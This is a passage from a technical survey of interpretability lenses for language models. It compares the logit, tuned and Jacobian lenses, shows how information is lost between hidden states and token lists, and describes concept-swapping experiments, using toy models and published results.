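The tuned lens uses a kind of regression to find the linear map that best predicts the output from the state. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic asked to review the work, explains in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) why this picks up too much. If the state represents basketball, regression predicts what the final layer will represent, including associations and conclusions that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures the effect of representing basketball infinitesimally more strongly. Such a small change doesn't set off further non-linear processing, so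 the readout stays close to what the state already contains.

For example, suppose a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and one number $x$ in its hidden state represents "spider". In half of the texts used for fitting, $x$ is 0, and in the other half it is 2. The later layers add $0.5x$ to the logit of "spider". They also add 3 to the logit of "eight" whenever $x$ is above 1, no matter how far above.

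Regression fits a line through the two observed cases, with a slope of 0.5 for "spider" and 1.5 for "eight". At $x = 2$ it gives "spider" a score of 1 and "eight" a score of 3, so the answer hides the intermediate step. The derivative for "eight" is zero in both cases, because a tiny change at 0 or at 2 doesn't move $x$ across the threshold. The averaged derivative gives "spider" 1 and "eight" 0. This describes the model less accurately in one respect, since the spider did cause the "eight", but it shows the intermediate step that regression hides.

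The example works because $x$ is never near the threshold. If it followed a bell curve, some texts would fall where the score for "eight" rises steeply, and they would pull the average derivative up. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that the two slopes would then be exactly equal. For any suitably smooth function $f$ of a hidden state $h$ with a Gaussian distribution,

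$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The left side is the average Jacobian and the right side is the slope of a least-squares regression, so Nanda's argument can't hold for every distribution of hidden states. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real hidden states are far from Gaussian, with a few coordinates orders of magnitude larger than the rest. This rescues the argument in principle, but nobody has shown how much of the gap between the lenses the non-Gaussian shape explains. The tuned lens also has a bias term, which the J-lens lacks, and targets only the next token, whereas the J-lens also counts effects on later positions.

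Ostrow and colleagues put more weight on the averaging. They show that the strength with which $J_l$ transmits a direction $v$ is a product of three factors:

$$\|J_l v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect, while $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how consistent its direction is across later positions and across contexts. For example, a stronger "spider" representation makes "eight" more likely only when the question is about legs, and elsewhere it might make "web" or "silk" more likely. These effects point in different directions and largely cancel when averaged, while a general tendency to say "spider" remains. Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small artificial models and warn that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians it averages.

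Yan and colleagues also suggest why the J-lens, too, fails in early layers. On Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, they found that the errors from the linear approximation and from non-Gaussian states both grew with distance from the output.

### How the three lenses compare

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tests the spider example on Gemma-3-4b, an open Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, followed by "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layers 22 to 24.

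Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The answer to one prompt was "red", which the model could reach by identifying Mars. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but gave fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" ranked lower at some layers.

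The researchers tested the lenses systematically on six sets of prompts, each requiring an intermediate concept that appeared neither in the prompt nor as the next token. A lens recovered the concept if the concept ranked among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, and the researchers combined the recovery rates for many values of $k$ into one score. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step factual questions and associations, and larger on multilingual prompts, order of operations, poetry and typing errors. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token had little chance of recovering the concept. The test favours the J-lens because it measures what that lens was designed to do. It also counts recovery at any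 single layer as a success, so the scores provide little evidence of how clear the readout is at the other layers.

Interventions gave stronger evidence. The researchers erased each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the hidden state and measured how much the output changed. On multi-step questions, erasing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as erasing either of the other lenses' directions. In models of three sizes, swapping one concept for another along J-lens directions also changed the answer to fit the new concept more often than swapping along the other lenses' directions.

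The order reverses when the lenses predict the model's own next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. This fits the toy model, where the J-lens left out the constant additions. A detector that relies on how early the readouts converge on the output may therefore work worse if a J-lens replaces the logit lens.

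The comparison also showed that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity. Once the researchers removed the lens's bias term, its readouts nearly matched those of the logit lens, so its advantage there came from the bias, a constant that does not depend on the text. This strengthens the doubt about the common words that Gupta and colleagues saw in early layers with a tuned lens, because a constant that favours frequent words would produce them on any input. None of the three lenses gave meaningful readouts at these depths. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), J-lens readouts of Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth.

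Much of the J-lens's lead over the logit lens seems to come from counting later tokens. Nanda points out that versions restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only mildly in Anthropic's own tests. Later tokens could matter because a model retrieves facts before it is clear whether they will be needed. At "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", for example, it retrieves "basketball", which is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear somewhere later, so a lens that scores only the next word tends to miss it. Nanda also reports that Gurnee and colleagues found visibly better readouts in somewhat earlier layers even with the restricted version, though this improvement hardly shows up in the tests.

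An experiment by Yan and colleagues suggests that later tokens matter more for some tasks than others. They counted the layer-position pairs where an intermediate concept appeared in the top ten of a J-lens for Qwen3-8B. Across six tasks, the full lens averaged 18.7 such pairs, a version using only the current position averaged 17.1, and a version using only later positions averaged 15.0. But on multi-step questions, the later-positions version matched the full lens (16.8 against 16.6), while the current-position version fell to 13.3. They didn't test the logit lens, so we can't tell from these results how much of the J-lens's lead over it comes from later tokens.

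Nanda's own replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B reproduced the multilingual and typing-error results but not the poetry and arithmetic results, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because the model was weaker. On multi-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so that test gave little evidence that the lens had found a separate step.

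### Lenses depend on the text used to fit them

Unlike the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens must be fitted on a body of text, and the choice of text matters a great deal. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted separate J-lenses on English and Chinese web text for Ministral-3-8B, an open model from the French company Mistral. They applied the lenses to the same hidden states, taken from the last position of 80 prompts, and counted how often the top tokens differed. To see how much of the difference was due to chance, they fitted two lenses for each language, on separate sets of 100 texts.

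| Lenses compared | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| English and English | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Chinese and Chinese | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

At layer 22, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on every prompt. Two lenses fitted on the same language disagreed on at most 10%, so random variation between text samples can't explain the difference.

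On Qwen3.5-9B, J-lenses fitted on English and Chinese text disagreed on 51% to 80% of prompts, depending on the layer. English and German lenses disagreed on up to 87%, even though the languages share an alphabet and the researchers excluded words that look alike. Using 300 texts per lens instead of 100 barely changed these rates, so the disagreement isn't simply due to too little data. Linear translators related to the tuned lens were just as sensitive to the language of the text, with English and Chinese versions disagreeing on up to 94% of prompts. The choice of method also mattered, since a J-lens and a translator fitted on the same English text ranked different tokens first on 49% to 92% of prompts.

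Some dependence on the text follows from the J-lens's definition, because the lens averages a state's effect over contexts, and concepts in a Chinese context are naturally expressed in Chinese words. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens decoded the layer-26 state of Qwen3.5-9B as "London", and the Chinese lens decoded it as "伦敦", Chinese for London. Both readings are sensible because the state represents the city without being tied to either word. He and colleagues found that the two lenses often draw on the same underlying feature when their top tokens differ.

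Checking a reading against several fits takes a lot of compute. Fitting a J-lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 texts took He and colleagues about 11 hours on one graphics processor, and they estimate 110 hours for the 1,000 texts in Anthropic's recipe. Gurnee and colleagues report that as few as ten texts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses, which makes it feasible to check a reading against several smaller fits.

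### Do models think in English?

Gurnee and colleagues obtained English tokens from the middle layers on a Chinese prompt and took this as evidence that the model computes in English. The results of He and colleagues make that inference unsafe. On 39 of 80 Qwen prompts, the most frequent script across layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens for the same hidden states, so the language of the tokens came from the lens at least as much as from the model.

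The logit lens isn't fitted to any text, but it can also overstate English. Nanda suspects that English tokens may have longer rows in $W_U$, which would make their logits vary more and put them at the top of the list more often, whatever the model was doing. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared several methods on up to 12 models and 27 languages. In later layers, the logit lens gave more probability to English, while the tuned lens favoured the language of the task, perhaps because it predicts the output early. A third method, which involved no decoding, modelled the region that each language's hidden states occupy and checked which region a new state fell into. It showed less English than the logit lens, particularly between half and three quarters of the way through models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1.

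The idea of an English stage has some support from outside the lenses. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another and records how the output changes. The logit lens results largely agreed with the patching results. On prompts leading from English to Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, the probability of English function words such as "the" rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. With Russian as the target, Cyrillic tokens stayed at 5% to 10% until layer 23 and reached 97% by layer 33. Both methods indicated a default towards English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script, which the model later overrides. This supports a claim about how the model selects its output language, not the broader claim that it reasons in English.

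## Where information is lost between the hidden state and the token list

Even when a lens lines up well with the model's final coordinates, its output is usually a short list of tokens, which holds far less information than a hidden state. The projection onto the vocabulary discards almost nothing, so most of the loss comes from what researchers do with the scores afterwards.

### Why the projection loses so little

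A typical vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. The unembedding matrix of Qwen3-8B has 151,936 rows and 4,096 columns, as Xu (2026) reports in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. If $x$ is the normalised state, the logits $z = W_U x$ amount to 151,936 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns. When no column of $W_U$ is a combination of the others (full column rank), two different states can't produce the same logits, and the pseudoinverse recovers the state:

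$$x = (W_U^\top W_U)^{-1} W_U^\top z$$

The recovery is exact under that condition, but without it the lost information cannot be recovered. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) explains this for linear maps in general.

The toy model with four tokens is small enough to solve for the late state's coordinates by hand. Without normalisation, the late state has logits of 4.01 for "Paris", 2 for "Rome", 3 for "the" and −3 for "of". Rome's logit is twice the second coordinate, so that coordinate is 1. The logit of "the" is the sum of the first two coordinates, so the first is 2. Paris's logit is twice the first coordinate plus a hundredth of the third, so the third is 1.

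Softmax also discards a constant shared by all the logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they determine the logits only up to that constant. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) also encountered this limit. The constant cancels in differences between log-probabilities. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used such differences to recover final hidden states from a model's outputs. For a state of $D$ numbers, the log-probabilities of $D+1$ tokens are generally enough to recover it up to a fixed linear transformation. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimated that this would take about 4,600 of the 100,277 tokens. In practice they used $D+100$ random tokens, because some of the first $D$ tokens probably had nearly dependent rows in the unembedding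 matrix.

Real models may only barely meet these conditions. Xu found that a few directions in the Qwen models have almost no effect on any logit. Gemma-4 applies a non-linear cap to its logits, as He and colleagues note. The cap is invertible if it always increases with its input, but it pushes large logits closer together, so recovering them requires more precision. The tuned lens and the J-lens each apply their own matrix before $W_U$, and any direction that matrix maps to zero is lost.

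The softmax bottleneck limits what a model can express at the output, but it doesn't remove information from the hidden state. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) showed that a model whose hidden states have too few dimensions can't produce every probability distribution that natural language requires. According to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), the bottleneck doesn't restrict which token can rank first or how probable that token can be.

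### A truth mark that the token list doesn't show

Suppose the third coordinate of the toy model's state marks whether the model treats the statement as true, with 1 for true and −1 for false. Two states that differ only in this mark give almost the same readout:

| Token | Logit at (2, 1, 1) | Probability | Logit at (2, 1, −1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4.01 | 0.667 | 3.99 | 0.663 |
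| the | 3 | 0.243 | 3 | 0.246 |
| Rome | 2 | 0.089 | 2 | 0.091 |
| of | −3 | 0.001 | −3 | 0.001 |

The ranking is identical, and nobody would read anything into the difference between 0.667 and 0.663. Yet a simple formula recovers the mark exactly:

$$\frac{z_{\text{Paris}} + z_{\text{Rome}} - 2z_{\text{the}}}{0.01}$$

This formula gives (4.01 + 2 − 6)/0.01 = 1 for the first state and (3.99 + 2 − 6)/0.01 = −1 for the second. The first two coordinates cancel, leaving only the third. The weights on the three logits add up to zero, so the formula gives the same result on log-probabilities.

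A person reading tokens can miss information that a trained classifier could extract from the same logits. The logits and the hidden state contain the same information here, but it is much easier to learn from the state. A probe on the state could read the mark with a weight of 1 on the third coordinate. A classifier on the logits would need weights of 100, 100 and −200, so an error of 0.001 in each logit could shift its result by as much as 0.4. Training also commonly penalises large weights.

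### Singular values as amplification

The singular values of $W_U$ measure how strongly it amplifies different directions of the state. The singular value decomposition writes the matrix as

$$W_U = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i v_i^\top$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the hidden state space, and the $a_i$ are the corresponding patterns of change across the vocabulary. Moving the state by one unit along $v_i$ moves the logit vector by a distance of $\sigma_i$. The toy matrix has singular values of about 2.83, 2 and 0.005, and the direction with the smallest value is almost exactly the truth mark. Because the pseudoinverse divides by the singular values, it magnifies errors in the logits about 200 times along that direction.

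Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied these weakly amplified directions in Meta's Llama 2 models and called the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark". He found that they help attention heads get rid of surplus attention. A head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over earlier positions even when none of them holds useful information, and it sends the surplus to the first token, the "attention sink". In Llama 2 13B, the feed-forward block of layer 3 writes a very large and almost entirely dark vector at that position, so attending to it barely affects the logits. Cancedda had initially guessed that models might use the dark directions to keep information about the wider text without interfering with the next word.

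To test this explanation, Cancedda swapped the dark components of hidden states between different texts. The first token's state is the same in every text, so the swap left the sink intact. Swapping the components did not cause the sharp rise in prediction error that deleting them had caused. Deleting them at the first token alone did cause it. He concluded that the dark directions serve mainly to maintain the sink, though he tested only Llama 2 models, on a few hundred prompts.

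Later work suggests that dark components do more than that. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) disturbed the dark components at every token except the first. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B read 64 random tokens followed by the same 64, which it can normally predict by copying. Swapping dark components between sequences over four consecutive layers reduced copying accuracy by up to 95%. Swapping directions that are more strongly amplified, chosen to do the same damage to ordinary text prediction, left most of the copying intact.

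They also gave the models passages that contradicted well-known facts. Qwen3-8B normally preferred the passage's answer 88% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the dark components among positions in layers 20 to 23, that rate fell to 22%, compared with 81% for the control. On yes-or-no questions without a passage, accuracy dropped by only one or two percentage points. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the preference for the passage fell from 83% to 65%. Cancedda may have missed this role because he measured average prediction error on ordinary text, and that error also changed little in most of the new experiments.

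The model evidently uses information in directions that barely affect the token list. This information is about the supplied text, and whether models also store truth in such directions is a separate question. Kuleshova and colleagues use the relative size of the dark component to help detect answers that depart from a supplied text.

Directions with small singular values can also affect the model's predictions. Xu replaced the component of each final hidden state in the bottom 5% of directions with its average over many texts, using ten open models. This changed the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. A singular value measures the effect on all tokens' logits, weighted equally, whereas the prediction depends mostly on differences between the few plausible tokens. After "She poured the milk into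 the", for example, a small change in the difference between the logits of "cup" and "glass" can change which one is more likely. Xu found that the two most likely tokens differ unusually strongly along the bottom directions.

The toy model shows the same effect near a tie. At (1.5, 1.5, 1), the logits of "Paris", "Rome" and "the" are 3.01, 3 and 3, so "Paris" comes first. With the opposite truth mark, the logit of "Paris" is 2.99 and it falls behind both. Someone reading the token list would see the change but couldn't tell whether it came from the truth mark or from slightly weaker evidence for Paris.

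### The steps that discard information

Normalisation discards the length of the state before the projection, so (2, 1, 1) and (4, 2, 2) become identical. LayerNorm, the variant that subtracts the mean, also makes (2, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 2) identical. Normalisation loses one or two numbers out of thousands. The learned weights that follow discard nothing unless one of them is zero.

The length of a state can still matter to the model. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that write mainly into directions $W_U$ barely amplifies. Their output lengthens the state, so the normalisation shrinks all the other components and brings the logits closer together. In the toy model with normalisation, raising the third coordinate of (2, 1, 1) to 10 lowers Paris's probability from 0.58 to 0.35 without changing the ranking. A reader of the lens sees such a change in confidence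 but not its source. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium. Removing the top three such neurons lowered the entropy of the output by over 3% but changed the prediction error by only 0.1%. In a version of the model without LayerNorm, removing them had no effect.

Finite precision mostly affects the weakly amplified directions. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If Paris's logit were around 20, rounding would erase the difference of 0.02 that carries the truth mark. The order of tokens far down the list is also easily disturbed. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) tests 100 complete rankings from Pythia 70M, a very small open model, after a single training update that changed no weight by more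 than about 0.0001. No hidden state in the updated model could produce any of the 100 rankings exactly.

Keeping only the top $k$ tokens loses much more information. Many commercial interfaces expose the scores of the top 20, according to *What do your logits know?* Twenty logits give 20 equations in 4,096 unknowns, so the state can vary along at least 4,076 directions without changing any of them. The missing tokens add only a weak constraint, that each scores below the twentieth. In the toy model, the top three logits are enough to recover the truth mark, but the top two aren't. The states (2, 1, 1) and (2.01, 0.99, −1) have opposite marks but the same top two logits, 4.01 for "Paris" and 3 for "the".

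Keeping only the order of the tokens also discards the gaps between their scores. For a complete ranking, this may lose less information than it seems. Finlayson and colleagues cite a 1967 result that a matrix with $V$ rows and $d$ columns can produce at most on the order of $V^{2d}$ rankings. A random 7 × 3 matrix, for example, can produce 352 of the 5,040 possible rankings. Because the matrix can produce so few, each ranking carries a lot of information about the matrix and the state behind it. From many complete rankings, the researchers could approximately reconstruct the space spanned by the columns of Pythia 70M's $W_U$. Shorter lists revealed much less. With fewer than about 16,000 of the 50,304 tokens, the reconstruction matched that space less closely than the matrix of a sister model trained on slightly different data did.

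Lens displays often discard more information by printing only the top token. Even nostalgebraist's original post, *interpreting GPT*, calls this "a reductive window on the full distributions". Every hidden state in a large region gives the same top token, and both states in the truth-mark example lie well inside the region for "Paris".

Reducing the readout to a single statistic can preserve a trace of the mark, but mixes it with everything else that affects the statistic. The two states have entropies of 0.834 and 0.840. Lowering the first coordinate of (2, 1, 1) by a little over 0.01 would produce the same increase, so the entropy can't show whether the mark or the first coordinate changed. The truth margin used by Mann and colleagues has the same weakness, since it falls from 1.01 to 0.99 both when the mark flips and when the first coordinate drops by 0.02.

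All of these steps apply to a single position in the text, and choosing one position discards the information at the others, such as the trace of "plasma" at its first occurrence in the GPT-2 experiment. Nazir and colleagues measured how much using more positions helps. They trained a second model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the output probabilities of Llama 2 Chat. It reconstructed 24% of prompts exactly with probabilities from one position, 40% with 16 positions, and 51% with 64. For prompts asking for code, the figure rose from 3% to 60%. Their explanation is that a model may not use some parts of a prompt until later in its answer.

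### Capacity and useful information

An upper limit on what each kind of readout can carry follows from counting the possible outcomes. A choice among $N$ outcomes carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a state of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each, the limits are:

| What the reader keeps | Maximum number of bits |
|---|---|
| The whole hidden state | 65,536 |
| The top 20 tokens in order, with 16-bit scores | 664 |
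| The top 20 tokens in order | 344 |
| The top token | 17 |
| One 16-bit statistic, such as entropy | 16 |
| A yes-or-no answer | 1 |

Real readouts carry less information than this, because some tokens are much more common than others and many are already predictable from the text. The hidden state's 65,536 bits aren't all useful either, since many record tiny variations that may never affect the output.

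Distinguishing true from false takes one bit, so limited capacity is rarely the reason a readout fails to detect falsehood. In the toy model, the top token can carry two bits, but it carries no information about the mark because it is "Paris" whatever the mark's value.

Compression can't add information about truth. If $T$ is the truth of a statement, $h$ the hidden state and $f(h)$ any readout computed from it, then

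$$I(T; f(h)) \le I(T; h)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. An ideal decoder with unlimited examples would therefore do at least as well with the whole state as with any token list. But real decoders can fail to extract information that is present. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes an extreme case. Under conditions that GPT-2 meets, the final-layer states at all positions determine the input text uniquely, yet computing the text from them efficiently is a hard problem.

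With few labelled examples, a decoder can also do worse when it has more information. A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates has enough weights to usually fit 1,000 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Suppose one coordinate averages +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, the other 4,095 average zero for both, and every coordinate has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A simple classifier weights each coordinate by the difference between its averages for the true and false training examples. With 100 examples, it gets only about 56% of new statements right, because chance differences in the irrelevant coordinates outweigh the real difference in the informative one. A classifier that uses only the informative coordinate gets about 84% right from the same examples. With 10,000 examples, the whole-state classifier reaches about 80%.

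A compressed readout gains this advantage only if it keeps the right quantity. If it kept one of the other 4,095 coordinates, its accuracy would stay at 50% with any number of examples. Lens scores may be a reasonable choice because training has shaped $W_U$ to pick out distinctions that matter for predicting text. But training rewards separating true from false only where that helps predict the next word.

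Compression can lose useful information even when it keeps relevant features. He et al. tried to identify the intended sense of ambiguous words, such as "bug" for an insect or a software fault. The logit of "bug" alone doesn't separate the senses, since both use the same row of $W_U$, so they split each row into a sparse combination of shared features and measured how much each feature contributed to the logit. On Qwen3.5-2B, using eight features for each sense gave a balanced accuracy of 90%, while a classifier on the whole decoded state reached 96%. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 80% and 92%.

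## Measurements of how much information survives the readout

Two studies from 2026 measured how much information the readout loses in working models. Researchers at Apple trained probes to recover the contents of an image from smaller and smaller readouts. Gurnee and colleagues split hidden states into a part that a few token directions can express and a remainder, then tested which part controls the model's output.

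### Recovering an image from token scores

*What do your logits know?*, by Masha Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple, covers three open models that take both images and text: Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. The main images were computer-generated scenes of three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, in eight colours, two sizes and two materials. The researchers also made copies with added noise or blur. Each question took the form "Is there a yellow sphere in the image? Reply in one word". The answer is a single bit, so a readout that kept only what the answer needs would lose nearly everything about the scene.

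The researchers recorded the model's numbers at the point where it produces its answer and trained linear probes to predict properties of the image from them. Some probes received a full hidden state, from whichever layer worked best. Others received the tuned-lens scores of "yes" and "no" at every layer, or a selection of the final logits. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results were as follows, where the target is the object that the question asks about:

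| Input to the probe | Target's colour (accuracy) | Target's position (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 0.12 | 0.11 | 2.00 |
| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| "Yes" and "no" at every layer | 0.62 | 0.21 | 1.13 |
| "Yes" and "no" at the last layer | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.78 |
| About 70 final logits | 0.85 | 0.25 | 1.27 |
| About 550 final logits | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
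| About 550 final logits, only the top 20 visible | 0.48 | 0.16 | 1.55 |

The final logits of "yes" and "no" reveal almost nothing about the target's colour, but about 70 final logits reveal as much as the best hidden state. The other two models behaved similarly. In LLaVA, colour accuracy rose from 0.14 with two logits to 0.79 with twice as many logits as layers, compared with 0.81 for the best hidden state. In Llama, it rose from 0.14 to 0.75, compared with 0.78. This fits the earlier argument that most of the information loss comes from keeping only a few logits.

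The loss is larger for the other objects in the scene. With about 70 logits, the error in counting them was roughly halfway between guessing and the best hidden state. On two of the four other measures of background objects, the best hidden state gave accuracies of 0.67 and 0.65, while even 550 logits gave only 0.50 or 0.51, where guessing gives 0.50. A second set of images, photographs of everyday scenes, showed the same pattern. When the question was about something else, a probe on Qwen's best hidden state detected whether the picture contained a person with 0.94 accuracy. Two final logits gave 0.50, which is chance, and about 70 gave 0.73.

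Colour is also unusually easy to recover because the question often names it. In 73% of cases, the description of the target was an adjective and a noun, such as "yellow sphere", so the probe could presumably get some of the colour information from the model's processing of the question. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that properties named in the question were easier to recover, although recovery of unnamed ones was also well above chance. The questions never mention the target's position or the number of other objects, and the smaller readouts lost much more information about these.

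Tracking the scores of two tokens through every layer gives a probe as many numbers as taking the scores of 70 tokens at the last layer, but the two readouts preserve different information. The two-token trajectory was worse on colour (0.62 against 0.85) and somewhat better at counting the other objects (an error of 1.13 against 1.27). It may hold so much information partly because its shape depends on the image. In the photographs, the lens reading switched between "yes" and "no" more often from layer to layer when the image was noisier or the object less prominent.

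Tuned-lens scores from a single middle layer were almost always worse predictors than the final logits, even though the hidden states themselves were most informative in the middle of the network.

### What twenty visible scores retain

The accuracy of 0.85 overstates what a person could learn from a lens display. Fedzechkina and colleagues' "top 70" is a fixed set of the tokens whose highest score anywhere in the training data was largest, not the 70 highest-scoring tokens for each query. The probe receives the scores of all 70 tokens on every query, however low they rank. If a token usually ranks 300th but moves up to 250th when the target is green, the probe can use that change, but a person looking at a short sorted list would not see it.

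The last row of the table is closer to what a person sees. For each query, the researchers kept only the 20 highest scores and replaced every other score with the lowest of those 20. Qwen's colour accuracy fell to between 0.37 and 0.48, depending on the size of the fixed token set. The best figures for LLaVA and Llama were 0.56 and 0.36. Qwen's best accuracy on whether a photograph contained a person fell to 0.58.

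Even this probe has advantages over a human reader, because it gets exact numbers and learns what they mean from labelled examples. On the two properties the researchers checked, its accuracy began to level off only at around 5,000 queries. The information can also be unrelated to what the tokens mean. The final scores of different spellings of the answer, such as "Yes" and "NO", were enough to predict the colour of a sphere with an accuracy of 0.36, although a human reader would not think to look for it there.

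Each of these figures is a lower bound on the information present, because a different probe might find more. An earlier version of the study used small neural networks as probes. With about 550 logits, those networks scored 0.12 on Qwen's colours, no better than guessing, but a linear probe on the same kind of input later scored 0.85. With only two logits, the networks did better than the linear probes, identifying the type of noise in the image with an accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.37 for a linear probe and 0.33 for guessing.

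### Splitting a hidden state into words and a remainder

Gurnee and colleagues tested what the model uses, by changing parts of the hidden state and watching the output. Their starting point is the J-lens, which gives each token $v$ a direction $j_v$ at every layer, namely row $v$ of $W_U J_l$. Because there are more tokens than coordinates, these directions may span the whole space, and in that case enough of them together could express any state at all. The researchers therefore limit their number and allow only positive amounts. The J-space at a layer is the set of vectors of the form

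$$\sum_{v \in S} c_v\, j_v, \qquad |S| \le k, \quad c_v \ge 0$$

where $S$ is a set of tokens and $k$ is usually no more than 25. It is not a flat subspace, since each choice of $k$ tokens gives its own cone of possible vectors, and the J-space is all of those cones together.

Gradient pursuit approximates a state's J-space component, which is the point in the J-space nearest to the state. It picks the token direction that best matches the part of the state not yet explained, adjusts the amounts of all the directions chosen so far, and repeats until it has $k$ directions. The part of the state left over is the remainder.

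In the toy model, if $J_l$ is the identity, the token directions are the rows of $W_U$. The late state is then (2, 1, 1) = (2, 0, 0.01) + (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 0.99), where the first term is the row for "Paris", the second is half the row for "Rome", and the third is the remainder. The truth mark is almost entirely in the remainder. With the opposite mark, the J-space component would be the same and the remainder would be (0, 0, −1.01).

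A result by Ostrow and colleagues helps explain what ends up in the remainder of a real state. Write the singular value decomposition of the averaged Jacobian as $J_l = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. The direction for a token $q$ is then

$$j_q = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (u_i \cdot w_q)\, v_i$$

where $w_q$ is the token's row of $W_U$. Every token direction is a mixture of the same underlying directions $v_i$. Where the effects of some $v_i$ vary with the context and cancel in the average, $\sigma_i$ is small and no token direction contains much of $v_i$. A quantity that matters a great deal in particular contexts can therefore lie mostly outside the J-space.

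To estimate how many token directions are active at once in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers increased $k$, the number of token directions used in the reconstruction, until adding another improved it less than adding a random direction would. The median estimate was near zero in the first third of the network and about 25 in the layers where the J-lens gives readable output. At that number, the token directions explained at most 10% of the variance of the hidden states beyond what the random directions explained.

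The researchers had the model read lists of 80 words and counted how many of the words appeared among the top 25 J-lens tokens at each comma. With unrelated words, about six of those already read were present across all the readable layers together, and only one or two at a single layer. With words from one category, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words that the model had not yet reached. After "shark" alone, the readout contained "whale", "fish" and "submarine". A group of token directions can evidently stand for one broader concept, so 25 directions do not amount to 25 separate ideas. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point and suggests that the contents may be best understood as a single "state of mind".

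### Which part controls what the model says

Gurnee and colleagues next tested whether this small component has a larger effect than its size would suggest. For each concept, they asked the model to "Tell me about" it, recorded the hidden state just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting concept vector into a J-space component and a remainder, using $k = 16$. The J-space component held a median of 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

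They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and to name it. If it was about to say "Soccer", for example, they replaced the soccer component of its hidden states with a rugby component of the same size and let the computation continue. The replacement counted as a success if "Rugby" reached the model's top five outputs. They only swapped in items that had not been in the top ten beforehand.

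| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two items | 88% of trials |
| J-space components of the two concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders of the two concept vectors | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to depend on the J-space. Changing the remainder could cause later layers to compute the new concept and write it in token form. When the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values throughout, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

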